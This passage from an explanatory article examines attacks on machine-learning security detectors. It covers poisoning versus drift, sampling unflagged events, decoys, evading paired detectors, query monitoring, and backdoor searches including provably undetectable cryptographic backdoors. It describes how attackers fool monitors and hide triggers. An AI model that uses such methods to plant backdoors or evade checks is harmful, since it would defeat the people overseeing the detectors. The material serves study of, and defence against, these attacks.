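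| Poisoned training data | the usual number | many false alarms | worse |
| Harmless drift | many false alarms | fewer false alarms | about as good as before, or slightly worse on old examples |

Drift and poisoning differ most clearly in the effect of retraining. Retraining on correctly labelled recent data should help a detector adapt to drift, whereas retraining on poisoned data makes it worse. A flood of decoys and drift look alike in the second column, so the owners have to examine the events themselves. Decoys may come from a few addresses or copy known attacks against machines that aren't vulnerable to them. Drift is more likely to have an ordinary explanation, such as software the company installed that week.

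An attacker can blur these differences. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that attackers can also manipulate the tools that detect drift, because most of those tools assume that changes in the data are unrelated to the detector. Attackers respond to the detector, so a change in the data that follows each new version of the detector is suspicious.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who insert poisoned events during genuine drift. These events can keep the detector from adapting or make it adapt too much. They can also use up the owners' labelling budget, because they look like a new kind of activity that experts should examine. Owners can limit this by reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen events. An attacker who contributes 5% of the traffic will then take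 up only about 5% of that part.

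## Monitoring that reveals a hidden attacker

A fall in alarms is ambiguous because the alarm log doesn't record misses. If the hypothetical network detector catches 80 intrusions in a day instead of the usual 90, there may have been ten fewer intrusions, or the detector may have missed ten more. To tell which happened, owners need evidence that doesn't depend on the detector's output.

### Checking events that raised no alarm

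The most direct method is to draw unflagged events at random and have analysts examine them. Suppose an attacker hides 10 of the 90 intrusions that the detector normally catches. The detector then misses 20 a day instead of 10, among about 999,000 unflagged events. If the owners check a share f of those events, their chance of finding at least one of M misses is

1 − (1 − f)^M

With 10,000 checks, f is about 1% and the chance is about 18%. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 140,000 checks. At ten minutes each, even 10,000 checks a day would occupy about 208 analysts, compared with the 23 who normally handle the alarms.

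Finding no misses is weak reassurance, because even if there were 300 misses a day, 10,000 checks would find none about 5% of the time. Finding one miss doesn't reveal an attack either, because the detector misses ten intrusions on an ordinary day. The owners therefore have to estimate the miss rate. With 10,000 checks a day for 100 days, they would expect to find about 10 misses normally and about 20 during the attack. That difference is about three standard deviations, so they would need roughly three months of checks to be fairly confident that the miss rate had risen.

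Random checks need far fewer samples where harmful events are common. If 1% of delivered mail is spam, checking 300 messages at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one spam message.

Owners can also check risky events more often than others. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged events involve programs that recently arrived from outside the company. The owners use 8,000 of their 10,000 checks on this group and 2,000 on the other unflagged events. The table shows their chance of finding at least one miss.

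| Where the 20 misses are | Checks spread evenly | Most checks on the risky group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in the risky group, 10 elsewhere | 18% | 83% |
| All 20 elsewhere | 18% | 4% |

Weighted checks therefore help only if the owners are right about where misses occur, and an attacker who learns which events get checked most can avoid producing them. Focusing checks on scores just below the threshold can catch many ordinary misses, but a good disguise or a backdoor can push an event's score far lower. If some checks are fully random, the owners have at least a small chance of finding such an event.

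The NIST taxonomy describes a case in which reviewing uncertain events exposed attackers. A commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, sent analysts the pages it could not classify with confidence. Among 4,600 of these, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. That is one in 46, a far higher rate than random checks would give in the network example. The count excludes pages that the detector accepted with high confidence, so it doesn't show how many attackers succeeded completely.

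### Planted tests and decoys

Owners can send the detector harmful events of their own instead of searching for misses. Barreno and colleagues suggest a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them, and random points similar to the intrusions. If a newly trained detector misclassifies a disproportionate number of these, someone may have tampered with its training.

Owners need to count the results for each type of intrusion separately. In a test with 20 variants from each of 234 malware families, a detector might normally miss one variant per family. An attack that cuts detection of one family from 95% to 47% would raise that family's misses from 1 to about 11, which is hard to overlook. If the other families were unaffected, total misses would rise only from 234 to about 244, well within ordinary variation.

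This kind of test fails to reveal a backdoor whose trigger the owners don't know. The detector catches the known intrusions as usual because none of them carries the trigger, and random variants are unlikely to contain it. If a trigger consists of eight features and each has ten equally likely values, a random variant has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching it, so even a million variants would have only a 1% chance of including it.

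*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank's random checks will not reveal a backdoor that responds only to very rare inputs, such as a loan amount with particular final digits.

Barreno and colleagues also propose a honeypot, in which the owners lead attackers to believe that the detector never learned about a particular intrusion, then watch for increased use of that intrusion. The honeypot attracts attackers who are looking for a weakness, but someone who already has a backdoor doesn't need one. Barreno and colleagues call their proposed defences speculative and leave their effectiveness to future research.

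A decoy can also be a computer or account that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any login to it is suspicious, even if the learned detector classifies it as harmless, so the trigger does not protect the intruder. The decoy cannot detect intruders who never touch it.

### A second detector

A second detector can help analysts decide which unflagged events to check. Suppose it flags half of the 20 intrusions that the network detector missed, along with 0.1% of harmless events. Analysts would have about 1,000 more events to check, and about 10 would be intrusions. They would find one in about every 100 checks, compared with one in about 50,000 if they chose unflagged events at random.

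This calculation assumes that hiding an event from one detector does little to hide it from the other. But two detectors trained on the same data with similar features may well miss the same events. Yang and colleagues' study of malware drift detectors is a more realistic test, because the attacker knows about both models and tries to evade them together.

In that study, a neural network classifies files as malicious or harmless, and a drift detector ranks new files by how unfamiliar they look. Analysts examine the 500 most unfamiliar files and block any malware among them. The attack succeeds only if a malicious file is classified as harmless and stays out of those 500. In one collection of Windows programs, the analysts examined about 8% of the new files.

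The attacker knew 10% of the original training files and used them to build substitute models. The attacker then used these models to compute a single set of changes to apply to every malicious file. For the Windows programs, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features, because altering the others might break the file.

Larger changes to files generally helped the attack against the classifier alone, but could eventually make it less successful when the classifier was combined with a drift detector called CADE. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class, and heavily altered files ended up far from all of them. Adding more poisoned files could also weaken the attack. In separating the many poisoned files, CADE moved files with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless class, which made them look unfamiliar.

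Large changes to a file could work well against Transcendent, the other drift detector in the study, because it measured a file's distance from the boundary between malicious and harmless files. A file far on the harmless side could look typical even if it resembled no real harmless file. Poisoning Transcendent still sometimes had the same drawback for the attacker as poisoning CADE.

A second detector narrows the attacker's options but does not remove them. An attacker with good substitute models can search for a change large enough to fool the classifier but small enough to look familiar. The study also assumes that analysts judge all 500 files correctly. An attacker might try to combine flooding with hiding by filling those 500 places with strange but harmless files.

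### What comes to light later

When a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it (a chargeback), the bank can check whether its fraud detector had flagged the transaction. Chargebacks are independent of the detector's score, but they are imperfect labels because some customers never notice a fraudulent charge and others dispute payments they made.

Complaints also arrive late. If an attacker gets ten fraudulent payments a day past the detector and complaints take 45 days to arrive, about 450 payments will have gone through before the first complaint. By then, the owners may have retrained the detector several times, so they need to have kept the earlier versions and the scores those versions produced.

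A count of the attacks that a company notices leaves out those that succeed undetected, as a case in the NIST taxonomy shows. ID.me, which several American state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used fake driver's licences and various wigs to get past the service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

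An investigation after a break-in can recover the exact events the detector missed. The detector's owners can then run those events through its current and earlier versions, and remove parts of each event to see whether the detector then raises an alarm.

| Result of the test | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| An older version raises an alarm but the current one doesn't | Poisoning, drift, or a disguise made for the current version |
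| Removing one small part of the event brings back the alarm | A disguise or a backdoor trigger |
| No version raises an alarm, whatever the owners remove | The detector never learned to recognise this kind of event |

If the small part also hides unrelated malware from the detector, the detector has a general weakness, but this doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The suspected cause of the weakness in CylancePROTECT, for example, was Cylance's own whitelisting.

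Owners can look for missed malicious files without waiting for a victim by keeping old files and rescanning them as new information arrives. Rescanning can find files like those in EMBER2024's challenge set, which antivirus products missed at first. A detector that still has the same blind spot will miss the files again, so owners need newer signatures, a different product or an analyst's findings. Network traffic can be rescanned only if someone stored it.

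### Signs of preparation

Attackers often test a detector before they send the event that matters. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test messages, but later methods can need far fewer. The NIST taxonomy reports that recent attacks on models that the attacker can only query typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure covers models in general, not just detectors.

In such a search, the attacker usually submits many slightly different versions of one event. A monitor can store a compact summary of every submission and compare each new summary with earlier ones. A long series of close matches suggests that someone is adjusting an event to see how the verdict changes. But newsletters and successive builds of the same software also produce close matches, so the owners need a way to exclude them.

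An attacker who spreads 1,000 queries over 100 accounts and 30 days sends only one query from each account every three days. A monitor that compares submissions across accounts can still connect the queries. The attacker can respond by adding harmless variation, such as cropping an image or padding a file, so that the monitor's summaries of the submissions no longer match. They can also do most of the search on a substitute model and send only a few promising versions to the real detector.

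A monitor that catches a standard attack may fail against an attacker who knows how the monitor works. According to NIST, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting disguised inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each one. Not all of those defences were query monitors, but query monitors should be tested the same way.

Owners can also look for close matches in their training data. NIST cites a report that someone caused a family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) to be misclassified by submitting similar but not identical samples through a virus-sharing platform. But malware families naturally contain many similar files, so owners would have to examine who submitted them and how the labels had changed.

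### Searching the model for a backdoor

Owners can also search the finished model for a backdoor without waiting for someone to use it. In trigger reconstruction, they choose a label the attacker might want, such as "harmless", and look for a small change that, when made to almost any input, makes the model give it that label.

A well-known method for images, Neural Cleanse, does this separately for every label y. It looks for a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern p to put there. For a set of clean images x, it aims to

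minimise Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), y) + λ‖m‖

The first term is small when the model f labels the altered images y. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between the two. Making a clean model label every image "cat" usually takes a large mask. If someone has planted a trigger for "cat", a much smaller mask may be enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label whose mask is unusually small compared with the others.

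Most detectors have only two labels, so owners learn little from this comparison. They need to compare the result with results from similar detectors they know are clean.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest relevant set of tests. TrojAI, an American intelligence research programme, gave research teams clean and backdoored models and asked them to tell the two apart. The area under the curve (AUC) is here the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. In the trigger-reconstruction results, the AUC was 0.99 when the models were Android malware detectors but only 0.71 when they were detectors of botnet traffic, which passes between hijacked computers and whoever controls them.

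As with alarms, the meaning of these figures depends on the base rate, which here is the share of models that have backdoors. If the suspicion scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, a search with an AUC of 0.99 can find about 95% of backdoored models while wrongly suspecting 5% of clean ones. A search with an AUC of 0.71 would find only about 19% at the same false-positive rate. In several of the TrojAI data sets, about half the models had backdoors. If only one model in 100 did, only 16% of the models that the first search suspected would have backdoors, compared with 4% for the second.

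Reese and colleagues also explain that trigger reconstruction generally assumes a small, consistent trigger, and can fail when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. It can also take a lot of computation. In one round on object detectors, existing methods needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. A method designed for the task took a few hundred seconds.

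Recent attacks exploit these assumptions:

- *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) made the trigger less reliable, and Neural Cleanse could no longer distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones.
- *DF-LoGiT* (2026) used a trigger made of several patches that work in combination. When the researchers limited Neural Cleanse to small masks, it flagged "pencil sharpener", which was not the attacker's label.
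- *BadBone* (2026) tested six backdoored image models, and neither Neural Cleanse nor another reconstruction method, ABS, protected against the attack.

If a trigger works only half the time, the other half of the attacker's intrusions may raise alarms. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports near-perfect accuracy for DeBackdoor, one of the searches newer than Neural Cleanse, though DeBackdoor's own developers ran the experiments.

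A search may also find a trigger that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call a "natural trojan". A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut just like a planted trigger. A reconstructed trigger is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, but it is good evidence of a weakness that owners have reason to repair whether or not someone planted it.

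### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a model can contain backdoors that no efficient search can find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A search is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker in their proof is a company that trains a model for a client, so it has far more control than someone who uploads a few poisoned files.

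One construction hides the backdoor from clients who can only submit inputs and see the verdicts. The company adds a check to the model for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If an input contains a valid signature, the model reverses its normal verdict. To find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, a client would have to forge a signature, which is computationally infeasible without the key.

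A backdoor that uses a signature check works with any model, but a client who can inspect the model's code may notice the check. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built such a backdoor for image classifiers and reported that running it added considerable overhead.

The other result covers clients who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that transforms each input with randomly chosen waves and then trains a simple classifier on the results. The company uses the correct algorithm and data but chooses waves with a hidden regularity in one secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction reverses the classifier's decision.

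Anyone without the secret would have to solve the "continuous learning with errors" problem to tell the waves from truly random ones. That problem is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some modern encryption relies on similar problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a comparable proof for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

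The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist in these models, but not that every backdoor is undetectable, or that an attacker can hide one this well in the decision trees and deep networks that many detectors use. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably fall short of this strong form of undetectability, because existing statistical defences can expose them. Owners who specify the training algorithm can also supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them correctly. This is harder when they are paying the company for its expertise in designing the model.

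Later work has both weakened and extended the result. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the secret in the Fourier construction gives its holder no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find equally good or better ways to fool the model. A client could therefore discover that the model is easy to fool without finding the backdoor.

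Bogdanov and colleagues then construct a different backdoor for deep networks. Someone who holds its secret can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could give a harmful event nearly the same score as a harmless one. Nobody without the secret can find such pairs efficiently. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, even a search with unlimited computing time can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

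The construction requires a random first layer that training never changes, and later layers that neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. The proof does not cover detectors without these properties. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the idea to already trained image classifiers under different assumptions.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can only poison labels, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn to detect the trigger. If training on labelled examples can teach a model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get a copy of the rule. If the backdoor fails on 3% of triggered inputs and activates on 1% of others, the copy will be wrong on at most 3% of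 inputs.

The defender needs representative, labelled examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after a break-in. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It doesn't directly cover clean-label attacks on malware detectors, because those attacks plant the trigger through the files, not the labels. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct the rules that the attacker managed to install, but neither succeeded with a rule designed to be hard to learn.

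Owners may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user can make an error very unlikely without learning which inputs go wrong.

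The method works because addition relates the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models when the true labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple rules, such as shallow decision trees. Their motivating example is a tax-fraud detector whose developer secretly exempts favoured people, but they don't show that real tax fraud follows such a rule. Whether a program is malicious probably depends on its features in a more complicated way, so the method is not yet a practical defence for a malware detector.
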